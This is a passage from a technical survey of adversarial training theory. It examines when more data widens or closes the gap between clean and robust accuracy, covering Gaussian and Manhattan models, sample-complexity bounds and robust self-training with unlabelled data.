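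Above $\mu$, more data does eventually hurt. At a radius of 1.1, with everything else unchanged, the clean loss is −0.33 with one sample, −0.44 with four, −0.42 with sixteen, −0.31 with a hundred and −0.06 with a thousand. It reaches its lowest point near

$$n = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\varepsilon\mu}\log\frac{\varepsilon+\mu}{\varepsilon-\mu},$$

which is between five and six samples here, and then rises towards zero. Normal training has a clean loss of −1 in the limit, so the gap approaches 1 and the cost is permanent. At a radius of exactly $\mu$, the published theorem has the loss rising, but it really falls towards $-\mu W/2$.

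The 2021 version by Min and colleagues attributes the harm to a larger dataset giving the adversary more data to corrupt. The corrected classifier suggests a simpler explanation. With few samples, $u$ is noisy and often exceeds 1.1 by chance, so adversarial training keeps a feature that is useful on unaltered inputs. With a thousand samples, $u$ is almost always close to its true value of 1, so adversarial training drops the feature. This is correct for the robust objective, because a weight of 1 would have an average robust loss of $-1 + 1.1 = 0.1$, compared with zero for a weight of zero. The extra data therefore improves the robust loss but lowers clean accuracy, because it removes the sampling error that had led training to keep the feature.

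### A finite-sample gap that lasts a long time

When $\varepsilon$ is below $\mu$, the gap eventually closes, but this can take a very large sample. With a radius of 0.9, Chen and colleagues' formula guarantees that the gap grows until at least 18 samples, and it peaks at about 24. The rise lengthens only slowly as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\mu$, because of the logarithm in the formula. The decline is much slower than the rise, because the gap is small only once the standard error of $u$ is well below $\mu - \varepsilon$, which takes a number of samples proportional to $\sigma^2/(\mu-\varepsilon)^2$.

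| Training | Samples needed to get within 5% of the best clean loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 16 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.5 | 44 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.9 | about 1,080 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.99 | about 108,000 |

At a radius of 0.99, someone with 10,000 samples would see a clean gap of about 0.31 and might well conclude, wrongly, that it was permanent, as it would be at a radius of 1.01. No curve of moderate length can distinguish the two cases. The CIFAR-10 curves that stop at 50,000 pictures have a less serious form of the same problem.

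Because the gap can grow and then shrink, a growing gap is poor evidence of a permanent trade-off. In linear regression, a growing gap came from perturbations that change the correct output, and a shrinking one came from limited data. Here a single mechanism produces both, at different sample sizes. Normal training needs only the sign of $u$, which it learns quickly, while adversarial training doesn't benefit from new data until $|u|$ exceeds the radius. The gap grows while only normal training is improving, and closes when adversarial training catches up. The growing gaps that Tsipras and colleagues measured and the shrinking ones on CIFAR-10 could in principle be different parts of one such curve.

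Consistent perturbations are sufficient for robust training to become as accurate as standard training with enough data, but the case below $\mu$ also shows that they aren't necessary. The perturbations here change the label odds, yet with unlimited data both kinds of training return the weight $W$. Whether the accuracy gap disappears depends on whether the predictor with the lowest robust loss also has the lowest clean loss.

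### Features of different strength

Real inputs have strong and weak features, and the radius $\varepsilon$ may lie between their means. Each feature with $\mu_j < \varepsilon$ then adds $\mu_j W$ to the permanent gap, while the gap from features with $\mu_j > \varepsilon$ goes to zero as the training set grows. One dataset can therefore have both a permanent and a finite-sample trade-off.

In this mixed case, double descent can return even with the correct classifier. Suppose there is one feature with mean 1.1 and five with mean 0.5, all with standard deviation 2, and the radius is 1. The clean loss is:

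| Samples | 1 | 4 | 16 | 81 | 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | −0.85 | −1.18 | −1.03 | −0.77 | −1.04 | −1.10 |

The clean loss falls at first as the signs become clearer. It then rises as adversarial training discards the five weak features, and falls again as it keeps the strong one more reliably. Even with unlimited data, the clean loss is higher than it was with four samples. This example is outside the published theorem, which requires the radius to be below every mean, but its loss curve has the shape that Min and colleagues described.

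It also affects how much the strong regime matters in practice. In the 2021 version, Min and colleagues say they included this regime mainly for completeness, since perturbations in practice are usually smaller than the signal. After the correction, it is the only one of their three regimes where more data hurts. But the signal has a single size only when all features are equally strong. A photograph may contain some patterns too strong for the adversary to overcome and many faint ones that are each weaker than the perturbation. Tsipras and colleagues used such a mixture to construct their permanent trade-off.

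Chen and colleagues found the same two kinds of gap in a model with discrete inputs. Each coordinate equals $y\theta$ with probability $(1+\tau)/2$ and $-y\theta$ otherwise, so its mean is $\tau\theta$. The gap's overall trend rises or falls as before, but the gap also jumps up and down between neighbouring sample sizes because $u$ can take only a few values. With $\theta = 1$ and a radius of 0.2, four samples can give an average of 0, ±0.5 or ±1, so adversarial training keeps every feature that normal training uses, and the gap is zero. With seven samples, a four-to-three split gives an average of 1/7, which is below the radius, so a gap appears. With eight samples, the closest unequal split gives 0.25, and the gap is zero again. The correction halves these gaps too, since the classifier is the same function of $u$.

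### From linear loss to mistakes

Clean error depends only on which side of the decision boundary an input lies, while a linear loss also depends on how far the input is from the boundary. With one coordinate, the two measures are closely linked. The largest gap in the table for radius 0.9 is 0.38, at 16 samples. This corresponds to 7.2 percentage points of clean error if the classifier guesses at random when its weight is zero.

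With more coordinates, the link is weaker. If there are sixteen features like the one in that table, adversarial training on sixteen samples keeps about nine of them. A classifier that uses nine features with the right signs mislabels 6.7% of inputs, compared with 2.3% for one that uses all sixteen. Dropping features therefore reduces accuracy as well as increasing linear loss, but the remaining features can partly compensate. In the example with one strong and five weak features, adversarial training mislabels 29.1% of inputs in the limit and normal training 23.1%, a permanent gap in clean error of 6 percentage points.

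The permanent drop in accuracy at radii above $\mu$ also depends on the classifier being allowed to set a feature's weight to zero. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that adversarial training with a linear loss can reach the lowest possible clean error at an arbitrarily large radius. This could happen, for example, with a single coordinate whose weight must have size exactly $W$. The penalty $\varepsilon|w|$ is then the same for every allowed weight, so adversarial training returns the same classifier as normal training.

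Linear losses are popular in this literature because the trained classifier has a closed form. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) warns that clean and robust accuracy can behave very differently under nonlinear losses, the kind engineers use. But a permanent drop in accuracy can occur with other losses too. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) measures clean classification error with unlimited data, for simplified versions of the networks behind language models. At any positive radius, the error exceeds the lowest possible error by a constant if a dimension $r$ of the problem is at least 2, and equals it if $r$ is 1. When $r = 1$, adversarial training can change only the length of the solution, which does not affect the predicted class, but when $r$ is larger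 it also changes the direction.

### The Manhattan model

Min and colleagues also proved a result for the 0-1 loss that does not use the faulty formula. This loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct label, so the clean loss equals the clean error.

The Manhattan model has $N$ positions along a horizontal axis. Each position has one positive point at height $\mu$ and one negative point at height $-\mu$, and all $2N$ points are equally likely. The classifier is a step function $f$ that labels everything above it positive and everything below it negative. Many step functions may fit the training data equally well, and the tie is broken by taking one with the smallest total area between $f$ and the axis. Normal training therefore always returns the axis, which classifies every point correctly.

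Suppose the training set contains only the positive point at some position. To classify it correctly under every perturbation, $f$ must drop to $\mu - \varepsilon$ there. If $\varepsilon$ is less than $2\mu$, this height is still above the negative point, so $f$ classifies that point correctly too. If $\varepsilon$ is more than $2\mu$, $f$ passes below the negative point and mislabels it. When the sample contains both points, $f$ cannot classify both correctly under every perturbation, so it fits whichever class has more samples at that position and gets the other wrong. At a position with no data, $f$ stays on the axis and gets both right.

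For $2\mu < \varepsilon \le 1/2$, every sampled position therefore costs one of its two points, and clean error is half the expected share of positions in the sample:

$$R_{\text{clean}} = \frac12\Big[1 - \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^n\Big].$$

The proof by Min and colleagues omits the factor of one half, but this does not affect their conclusion that clean error rises with every added sample. With ten positions, clean error is 5% after one sample, 33% after ten and almost 50% after fifty. Normal training has no clean error at any sample size, so these figures are also the clean gap, which more data never closes.

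The cause is a direct conflict between labels. The points at one position are $2\mu$ apart, so the adversary can move a positive point exactly onto the negative one. Misclassifying one of the two is a reasonable response, since a boundary along the axis gets both wrong under attack. Robust error falls from 100% towards 50% as clean error rises from zero to 50%. For $\varepsilon$ below $2\mu$, clean error is zero at every sample size, so the Manhattan model has no finite-sample trade-off. Min and colleagues present it as a way to study the 0-1 loss mathematically, not as a model of real data.

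### Simulations with other losses

The simulations by Min and colleagues train the models directly, so the faulty formula does not affect them either. They found a change from helpful to harmful data in every setting:

| Setting | More data lowers clean loss | More data raises clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 0-1 loss, $\mu = \sigma = 1$ | radius up to 0.5 | radius above 1 |
| Support vector machine, class means ±(1, 1) | radius up to 0.5 | radius of 0.7 and above |
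| Regression, standard normal inputs | radius up to 0.6 | radius of 0.8 and above |
| Regression, Poisson inputs with mean 5, plus 1 | radius up to 4 | radius of 7 and above |

The 0-1 simulation also has an intermediate range, with radii between 0.7 and 1, where clean error rises and then falls. The data are the same two Gaussian classes in one dimension, and the classifier labels everything above a threshold positive. Adversarial training is equivalent to shifting every positive sample down by $\varepsilon$ and every negative sample up by $\varepsilon$, then choosing the threshold with the fewest mistakes on the shifted data. Several thresholds are usually tied. Min and colleagues chose among them either at random or by taking the one with the lowest test error, and saw the same pattern both ways.

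This is the best evidence that more data can temporarily hurt even when the radius is smaller than the signal. The harm disappears with enough data, because for $\varepsilon < \mu$ the best threshold on unlimited shifted data is zero, which is also the most accurate one on unaltered data. Error probably rises at first because robust training does unusually well on tiny samples by chance. With a single training point and a radius of 0.9, the random tie-break puts the threshold at the shifted point, which lies near zero on average. The expected clean error is 24%, compared with 29% for normal training. With more points, the shifted classes overlap so much that the best threshold on the sample may lie far from zero, and it takes many samples for it to return. Above a radius of 1, the shifted classes have swapped sides. The threshold then moves outwards until nearly everything gets the same label,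 and clean error approaches 50%, compared with 15.9% for the best classifier, a gap that more data does not remove.

Support vector machines choose a linear boundary by minimizing the hinge loss, $\max\{0, 1 - y(w^\top x - b)\}$, plus a ridge penalty. Min and colleagues noted that more data raised the clean loss even at a radius of 0.7, below the signal level of 1, and suggested that weaker adversaries might be enough to harm more complicated models. But hinge loss depends on the length of $w$ as well as its direction. By symmetry, unlimited data gives both coordinates equal weights at any radius below 1, with or without an adversary, provided that the ridge penalty is small. The adversary only shrinks the weights. With unlimited data, a radius of 0.7 and a negligible penalty, adversarial training raises the clean hinge loss from 0.19 to 0.24, but the standard and robust classifiers mislabel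 the same 7.9% of inputs. Enough data therefore removes the drop in accuracy but not the increase in hinge loss. Above a radius of 1, the weights shrink to zero and the drop in accuracy is permanent too.

In the regression simulations, the output is $w^*x$ plus standard normal noise, and the clean loss is $(w-w^*)^2$ after rescaling. Even with unlimited data, robust training leaves a higher clean loss than standard training at every positive radius, including those where more data helps. As in Javanmard and colleagues' model, the best robust weight is always smaller in magnitude than $w^*$. For $w^* = 1$, normal inputs and a radius of 0.5, the rescaled clean loss therefore cannot fall below 0.23. Crossing the threshold in the table changes only whether the loss approaches its limit from above or from below.

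Min and colleagues concluded from the higher threshold that Poisson data are more robust, possibly because their values are at least 1 apart, while normal values get closer together as the sample grows. Most of the difference comes from the scale of the inputs. The Poisson inputs have a root-mean-square size of 6.4, compared with 1 for the normal inputs. Dividing by this size puts the Poisson threshold between 0.62 and 1.09, which covers all but the lower edge of the 0.6 to 0.8 range for normal inputs.

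## How many labelled samples would be enough?

For some adversaries, no number of labels removes the clean gap, as *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* and Min and colleagues show for large radii. Where the gap does close, some theorems give a lower bound on the number of samples needed, and others give a number that guarantees success but may be far more than necessary.

Most of these theorems concern robust error. Clean error is never higher than robust error, so a sample size that is sufficient for low robust error is also sufficient for low clean error. The lower bounds don't carry over to clean error, because achieving low clean error may take fewer samples.

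### Many weak coordinates

Schmidt and colleagues also studied two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, with means $\pm\theta^*$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, and $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. One training sample is then enough for a clean error of at most 1%. The classifier uses that sample, multiplied by its label, as its weight vector and predicts the sign of the weighted sum.

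For an adversary who can change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the number of samples needed for low robust error satisfies

$$c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The right side is a sufficient condition. With that many samples, averaging the products $y_i x_i$ gives a robust error of at most 1%, for radii between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. The left side is a lower bound for every learning algorithm. With fewer samples, expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1d)$, which is practically a coin flip. Later papers often shorten the rate to $\sqrt d$, as Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) do in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*. This leaves out the logarithm and the radius, although halving the radius cuts the requirement by a factor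 of four.

Suppose there are a million coordinates, each with mean $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label and a standard deviation of 20.6. A single coordinate predicts the label correctly only 51.9% of the time. At a radius of 0.25, the averaging classifier has these errors:

| Samples | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 99% |
| 20 | 0% | 26% |
| 30 | 0% | 0.2% |

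With one sample, each weight is mostly noise, with an average size of 16.4. The noise has random signs and largely cancels in the weighted sum, so a million advantages of 1 each add up to a reliable prediction. But the adversary can push each coordinate against the sign of its weight, and these pushes don't cancel. They reduce the sum by an average of $0.25 \times 16.4 = 4.1$ per coordinate, which is more than the advantage of 1. Averaging 30 samples lowers the average weight size to 3.1 and the reduction to 0.78, which is less than the advantage, so the attack no longer succeeds.

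The lower bound has a short proof. After $n$ samples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta^*$ is some vector $\bar z$. If no entry of $\bar z$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the adversary can subtract $\bar z$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one, without knowing which classifier it is attacking. The two classes then look the same given the training data, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

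The bound is loose at realistic sizes. For a randomly drawn class centre in a million dimensions, with the same noise and radius, it implies an expected robust error of at least 38% with one sample. With two or more samples, it rules out almost nothing, although averaging needs about 28 samples to reach a robust error of 1%.

The number of samples needed also depends on the type of data. If every coordinate is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, rounding each one to the nearer value undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one sample can again be enough for both standard and robust accuracy. A linear classifier cannot round, so it needs many more samples for robust accuracy. On MNIST, whose pixels are almost all black or white, Schmidt and colleagues found that a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of samples needed for robust accuracy. The layer made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

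These results reveal little about the clean gap. In the Gaussian example, one labelled sample brings clean error below 1%, and the other 27 only improve robustness. Schmidt and colleagues similarly found that clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy on SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. The theorem also counts only labelled samples, and Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that unlabelled inputs can replace many of them.

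### Classes with a gap between them

Gaussian classes overlap, so no classifier is perfect on them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues considered classes that a flat boundary can separate even after any allowed perturbation, so some linear classifier has zero error, both clean and robust.

Let $\rho$ be the diameter of the data divided by the margin, which is the distance from the best boundary to the nearest input. A maximum-margin classifier places the boundary as far as possible from the training points. With $n$ labelled samples, its expected clean error is at most a constant times $\rho^2/n$, regardless of the dimension $d$. But for every learning algorithm and sample size, some distribution with $\rho$ at most a fixed constant has expected robust error of at least a constant times $d/n$, as long as this is a meaningful error rate. At the same sample size, robust error can therefore exceed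 clean error by a factor proportional to $d$.

The difference arises when the radius leaves no space between the classes. Only one boundary is then perfectly robust, and the learner can find it only from inputs at the edge of each class. The number of edge points it needs grows with the dimension. Many other boundaries are perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs, and finding one is easy.

If some space remains, the dependence on dimension disappears. Bhattacharjee and colleagues adapted the perceptron, a simple algorithm that changes its weights whenever it mislabels a training point, so that it trains on the worst perturbation of each point. Its expected robust error is at most a constant times $\rho_r^2/n$, where $\rho_r$ is the same ratio measured after enlarging each class by all allowed perturbations. For data with diameter 20 and margin 1, and a Euclidean adversary, the ratio grows as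 follows:

| Radius | $\rho_r^2$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 1,764 |
| 0.9 | 47,524 |
| 0.99 | about 4.8 million |

This condition is sufficient for clean accuracy as well as robust accuracy. The clean error of the adversarially trained perceptron, and so its clean gap, is at most a constant times the number in the table divided by $n$. The lower bound on robust error does not imply one on clean error, because all of the unavoidable robust error could come from inputs that the classifier labels correctly until an adversary moves them.

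It is unclear how much this applies to photographs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose separated classes because real image classes tend to be separated, but a flat boundary in pixel space doesn't separate the classes of CIFAR-10. They extended the perceptron result, but not the lower bound, to kernel classifiers, which can have curved boundaries.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

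With few samples, adversarial training can reduce even robust accuracy, which it is meant to improve. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for a problem with noiseless labels and consistent perturbations. The input has one useful coordinate, equal to $+r/2$ or $-r/2$ depending on the label, and $d-1$ useless coordinates of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The adversary can change only the useful coordinate, by less than $r/2$, so it never reverses the sign. A classifier that uses only this coordinate makes no mistakes, with or without an attack.

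Both kinds of training return a maximum-margin classifier. Adversarial training at radius $\varepsilon$ computes it after moving every training point towards the true boundary by $\varepsilon$, which makes the useful coordinate look weaker. The classifier compensates by relying more on useless coordinates that happen to separate the training points. When the training and test radii are $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}$, its error is

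$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{te}})}{\sigma\,\tilde\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and $\tilde\gamma$ is the margin that the useless coordinates produce by chance. This margin is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ when samples are scarce. Setting $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}$ to zero gives clean error. A larger training radius raises both errors at every test radius.

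One of Clarysse and colleagues' simulations uses 1,000 dimensions, $r = 6$, $\sigma = 1$ and a test radius of 2.5. Training at the same radius, and using the typical value of $\tilde\gamma$, the formula gives approximately:

| Samples | Clean error, normal | Clean error, adversarial | Robust error, normal | Robust error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 37% | 37% | 48% |
| 200 | 0% | 23% | 23% | 45% |
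| 500 | 0% | 7% | 7% | 40% |
| 900 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 32% |
| 1,500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

With 50 samples, adversarial training makes predictions more stable. The share of inputs whose predicted label an attack can change falls from 37% to 21%. But clean error rises by 35 percentage points, and robust error includes both kinds of failure.

The gap in clean accuracy comes from having too few samples, and it almost disappears at 900, slightly less than one per dimension. Adversarial training continues to harm robust accuracy until about 2,000 samples, when the useless coordinates can no longer separate the training labels by chance. Both methods then use only the useful coordinate and make no mistakes. Adversarial training therefore never helps in this model, but this result is specific to an adversary who attacks exactly the right coordinate.

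Clarysse and colleagues found a similar pattern with neural networks, except that adversarial training helped once there was enough data. In one experiment, a pretrained network distinguished waterbirds from landbirds while an adversary darkened or brightened the bird. Adversarial training raised robust error when there were fewer than about 200 training pictures and lowered it when there were more. With 20 pictures and early stopping, which ends training when error on held-out pictures is lowest, robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after normal training. They saw the same reversal on subsets of CIFAR-10 when the adversary could black out a two-by-two-pixel patch.

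These attacks are visible and remove part of the evidence about the object. The usual attacks make invisible pixel changes across the whole picture, and adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy against them by 42 points. The experiments therefore show that adversarial training can be counterproductive with very small training sets, but they probably don't show that this happens at the training set sizes and perturbation radii common in research.

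### Stopping short of an exact fit

The number of labels needed also depends on how closely the model fits them. For the noiseless regression problem in which a ridge penalty lowers robust error, Donhauser and colleagues also derived the exact errors in the limit of large problems. With $\theta^*$ of length 1 and consistent perturbations of radius 0.4, their formula gives the following squared errors for the shortest exact fit and for the ridge penalty with the lowest robust error:

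| Parameters per sample | Clean, exact fit | Robust, exact fit | Clean, ridge | Robust, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Always predicting zero gives 1.00 for both errors. At eight parameters per sample, the most robust ridge fit barely improves on that, so much of its advantage over the exact fit comes from shrinking its predictions toward zero. At two parameters per sample, the ridge fit predicts much better than always predicting zero would, but it is only slightly more robust than the exact fit.

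Choosing the more robust fit raises clean error in every row, even though all the perturbations are consistent. One sample per parameter is enough to end this trade-off, because the exact fit then recovers $\theta^*$ and both errors are zero. It would not be enough if the outputs were noisy. The result also concerns one particular exact fit, and Peng and Yang note that such results don't rule out more robust exact fits.

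In classification, fitting the training data less exactly can lower both clean and robust error. Donhauser and colleagues trained a linear classifier adversarially on 1,000 samples with 8,000 dimensions, where only one coordinate determined the label. Stopping early or adding a ridge penalty lowered both errors compared with training until the margin was as large as possible. This also happened when they allowed only consistent perturbations, so label conflicts were not the cause. Normal training did worse than adversarial training on both measures, because training against this adversary favours classifiers that use few coordinates and the true classifier uses only one.

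Some of the clean error after adversarial training may therefore come from training for too long. An engineer can remove that part without collecting labels, so a clean gap measured at the end of training would overstate how many more labels the model needs.

### Boundaries of any shape

All the theorems above assume a simple form for the data or the classifier. Morris and colleagues allow a classifier of any shape. For finite data, they prove that if the sample is large enough to fill the space densely, the classifier's boundary lies within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the most accurate boundary, or within order $\varepsilon$ if the most accurate boundary is smooth.

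In the required sample size of roughly $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, the constant $C$ is about 1.5 for the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ guarantee and just over 2 for the $\varepsilon$ guarantee. At a radius of 0.1, ignoring constants and the logarithms in the two proved rates, this means:

| Guarantee | 3 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, $C = 1.5$ | about 32,000 | $10^{15}$ |
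| Distance of order $\varepsilon$, $C = 2$ | 1 million | $10^{20}$ |
| Distance of order $\varepsilon$, hoped-for rate | about 2,300 | about $2 \times 10^{10}$ |

The case $C = 2$ corresponds to having a sample in every ball of radius $\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon = 0.1$, those balls have radius 0.01, so each extra dimension multiplies their number by about 100, up to a factor of two.

Morris and colleagues expect balls of radius $\varepsilon$ to be enough, which would give a rate of $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^d$. They attribute the difference to a technical step in the proof. These are sufficient conditions, so the table doesn't show that $10^{20}$ labels are necessary in ten dimensions. The theorem also assumes that both classes occur throughout a region with as many dimensions as the input. Photographs probably occupy a set with far fewer dimensions, where fewer samples might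 be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Distance between boundaries is also a stricter measure than clean error. Near the most accurate boundary, the two labels are almost equally likely, so choosing the less likely one adds little error. Moving a smooth boundary by a small distance $t$ therefore raises clean error only in proportion to $t^2$. For two normal classes in one dimension with means of $\pm1$ and standard deviation 1, moving the boundary by 0.1 raises clean error from 15.87% to 15.99%, and moving it by 0.2 raises it to 16.35%.

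The theorem also requires the boundary to be accurate throughout the region considered, even where inputs are rare and mistakes hardly affect average accuracy. Recovering clean accuracy could therefore take far fewer labels than recovering the boundary, but the theorem gives no estimate of how many.

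## Can unlabelled data remove the cost?

The sample sizes in these theorems count labelled inputs. Labels are usually the expensive part of a dataset because people have to assign them, while unlabelled pictures are plentiful. Much of what adversarial training lacked in the linear examples does not depend on labels. Requiring a classifier to give the same answer when a picture changes slightly does not take a label, and the population covariance $\Sigma$ depends only on the inputs.

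### Robust self-training

Robust self-training first trains a model normally on the labelled data. This model then assigns a label, called a pseudo-label, to every unlabelled input. A second model trains adversarially on both the labelled and pseudo-labelled inputs. The first model trains normally because it only has to label unaltered inputs, and normally trained models are usually more accurate on those.

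Write $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $n$ labelled pairs, $\tilde x_j$ for the $m$ unlabelled inputs and $\tilde y_j$ for their pseudo-labels. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues wrote the second model's loss as a weighted sum of four parts:

$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i} \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{x'\in B(x_i)}\ell\big(f(x'),y_i\big) + \frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{j}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\big) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j}\max_{x'\in B(\tilde x_j)}\ell\big(f(x'),\tilde y_j\big).$$

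The first two parts are the normal and adversarial losses on labelled data, and the last two are the same losses on pseudo-labelled data. Keeping only the second part gives adversarial training, while keeping only the first and third gives ordinary self-training, a much older method.

Four groups worked on this idea independently in 2019, all aiming to raise robust accuracy. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed the procedure above in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues proposed a very similar one in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* Both groups tested their procedures by adding new pictures to CIFAR-10. Najafi, Maeda and colleagues replaced each pseudo-label with a set of soft labels weighted by their adversarial loss. Zhai and colleagues recomputed the pseudo-labels from the current model at every training step.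 These last two groups added no new pictures to CIFAR-10 and mostly tested their methods by hiding some of the labels in existing datasets.

### One label and thirty unlabelled inputs

Carmon and colleagues proved that unlabelled inputs can replace labelled ones in Schmidt and colleagues' problem with two Gaussian classes. Let $n_0$ be a number of labels that brings clean error to at most one third. When the number of coordinates $d$ is large enough, averaging the products $y_i x_i$ gives a robust error of at most 0.1% with

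$$n_0 \cdot 4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0} \ \text{ labels.}$$

Self-training reaches the same robust error with only $n_0$ labels and $n_0\cdot 288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabelled inputs. The guarantee requires 72 times as many inputs, but the number of labels no longer grows with the dimension.

Pseudo-labels can still help when a third of them are wrong, because wrong labels weaken the signal without adding a consistent error. If a share $q$ of the labels is wrong, the average of the products $\tilde y_j \tilde x_j$ is roughly $(1-2q)$ times the class centre, plus noise that shrinks as inputs accumulate. With $q = 1/3$, the signal falls to a third of its strength, and using about nine times as many inputs makes up for the loss.

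The factor of 72 is pessimistic for the example with a million coordinates and a radius of 0.25. The classifier trained on a single label has a clean error of 0.9%, so if it labels 30 more inputs, it gets about 0.3 of them wrong on average. Averaging these 30 gives a classifier with a robust error of about 1%, compared with 0.2% with 30 true labels.

More unlabelled data is needed when some of the inputs are irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues considered unlabelled data in which only a share $\alpha$ of the inputs has any connection to the labels. The number of relevant inputs needed then grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$, so the total grows by $1/\alpha^2$. If half the inputs are irrelevant, the total has to be four times as large.

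Both training stages in this model take averages, without an adversary. The theorem is therefore about how many labels robustness requires, and it provides no evidence about the clean gap.

### Why clean error cannot rise in noiseless linear regression

Raghunathan and colleagues proved in 2020 that robust self-training removes the clean gap in the linear problem where fitting perturbations raised clean error. They assumed exact outputs, consistent perturbations, and enough unlabelled inputs to know $\Sigma$ perfectly.

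The true parameter $\theta^*$ has zero loss on three of the four parts: it fits the labelled outputs, and its predictions do not change when an adversary perturbs a labelled or unlabelled input. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore turned these parts into strict requirements. Call a parameter vector an invariant interpolator if it meets all three, and let $C$ be the set of such vectors. The pseudo-labels contain errors, so matching them is a goal instead of a requirement:

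$$\hat\theta_{\text{rst}} = \arg\min_{\theta\in C}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde x^\top\theta - \tilde x^\top\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^2\big] = \arg\min_{\theta\in C}\ (\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}}).$$

The estimator is thus the point of $C$ closest to the normal fit, where $\Sigma$ defines the distance. The same distance determines clean error.

Theorem 2 of the paper states that the clean error of $\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}$ is never higher than that of the normal fit, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The paper uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for the first part, but a geometric proof is shorter:

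1. Linear equations define $C$, so it is flat, like a line or a plane.
2. The true parameter $\theta^*$ lies in $C$, because the outputs are exact and the perturbations are consistent.
3. Moving from the normal fit to the closest point of a flat set means moving at a right angle to the set, as measured by $\Sigma$. The normal fit, $\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}$ and $\theta^*$ therefore form a right-angled triangle.
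4. By Pythagoras,

$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) = L(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde x^\top\hat\theta_{\text{std}} - \tilde x^\top\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})^2\big].$$

The last term cannot be negative, so clean error cannot rise. The improvement equals the average squared difference between the new model's predictions and the pseudo-labels, so measuring it requires no extra labels.

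The second part of the theorem follows from invariance. An allowed perturbation changes neither the prediction nor the correct output, so the adversary cannot increase the error.

In the three-parameter example, the invariant interpolators are the vectors whose third weight is 1 and whose first two weights sum to 1. With variances of 1 and 10, the one closest to the normal fit is $(\tfrac{10}{11}, \tfrac{1}{11}, 1)$, the same vector that came from minimising the average squared output. The second column of errors uses the other true parameter that fits the same data.

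| Fit | Parameters | Clean error if the truth is (1, 0, 1) | Clean error if the truth is (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 10 |
| Augmented | (½, ½, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 0.09 | 9.09 |

For the augmented and self-trained fits, robust error equals clean error in both columns. When the truth is $(1, 0, 1)$, self-training has by far the lowest error of both kinds. When the truth is $(0, 1, 1)$, it still improves on the normal fit, as the theorem guarantees, but it is much worse than the augmented fit. The pseudo-labels come from a model with an error of 10, and self-training stays close to them, so it keeps most of that error. The theorem guarantees no loss of accuracy relative to normal training, so it is most useful when the normal model is already good.

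An appendix to the paper gives a method similar to adversarial training for computing the estimator. The method searches for a perturbation that changes the current model's predictions, adds the requirement that this perturbation have no effect, and solves the problem again. Each round adds a new direction, so the number of rounds is at most the number of parameters.

In the 2019 staircase simulations by Raghunathan and colleagues, adding just 1,000 unlabelled points was enough to give robust self-training about the same clean error as normal training. Its robust error was lower than that of either normal or adversarial training.

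### CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra pictures

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of a much larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Most pictures in that collection belong to none of the ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. They used its scores to choose 50,000 more pictures for each class and left out any that were close to a test picture.

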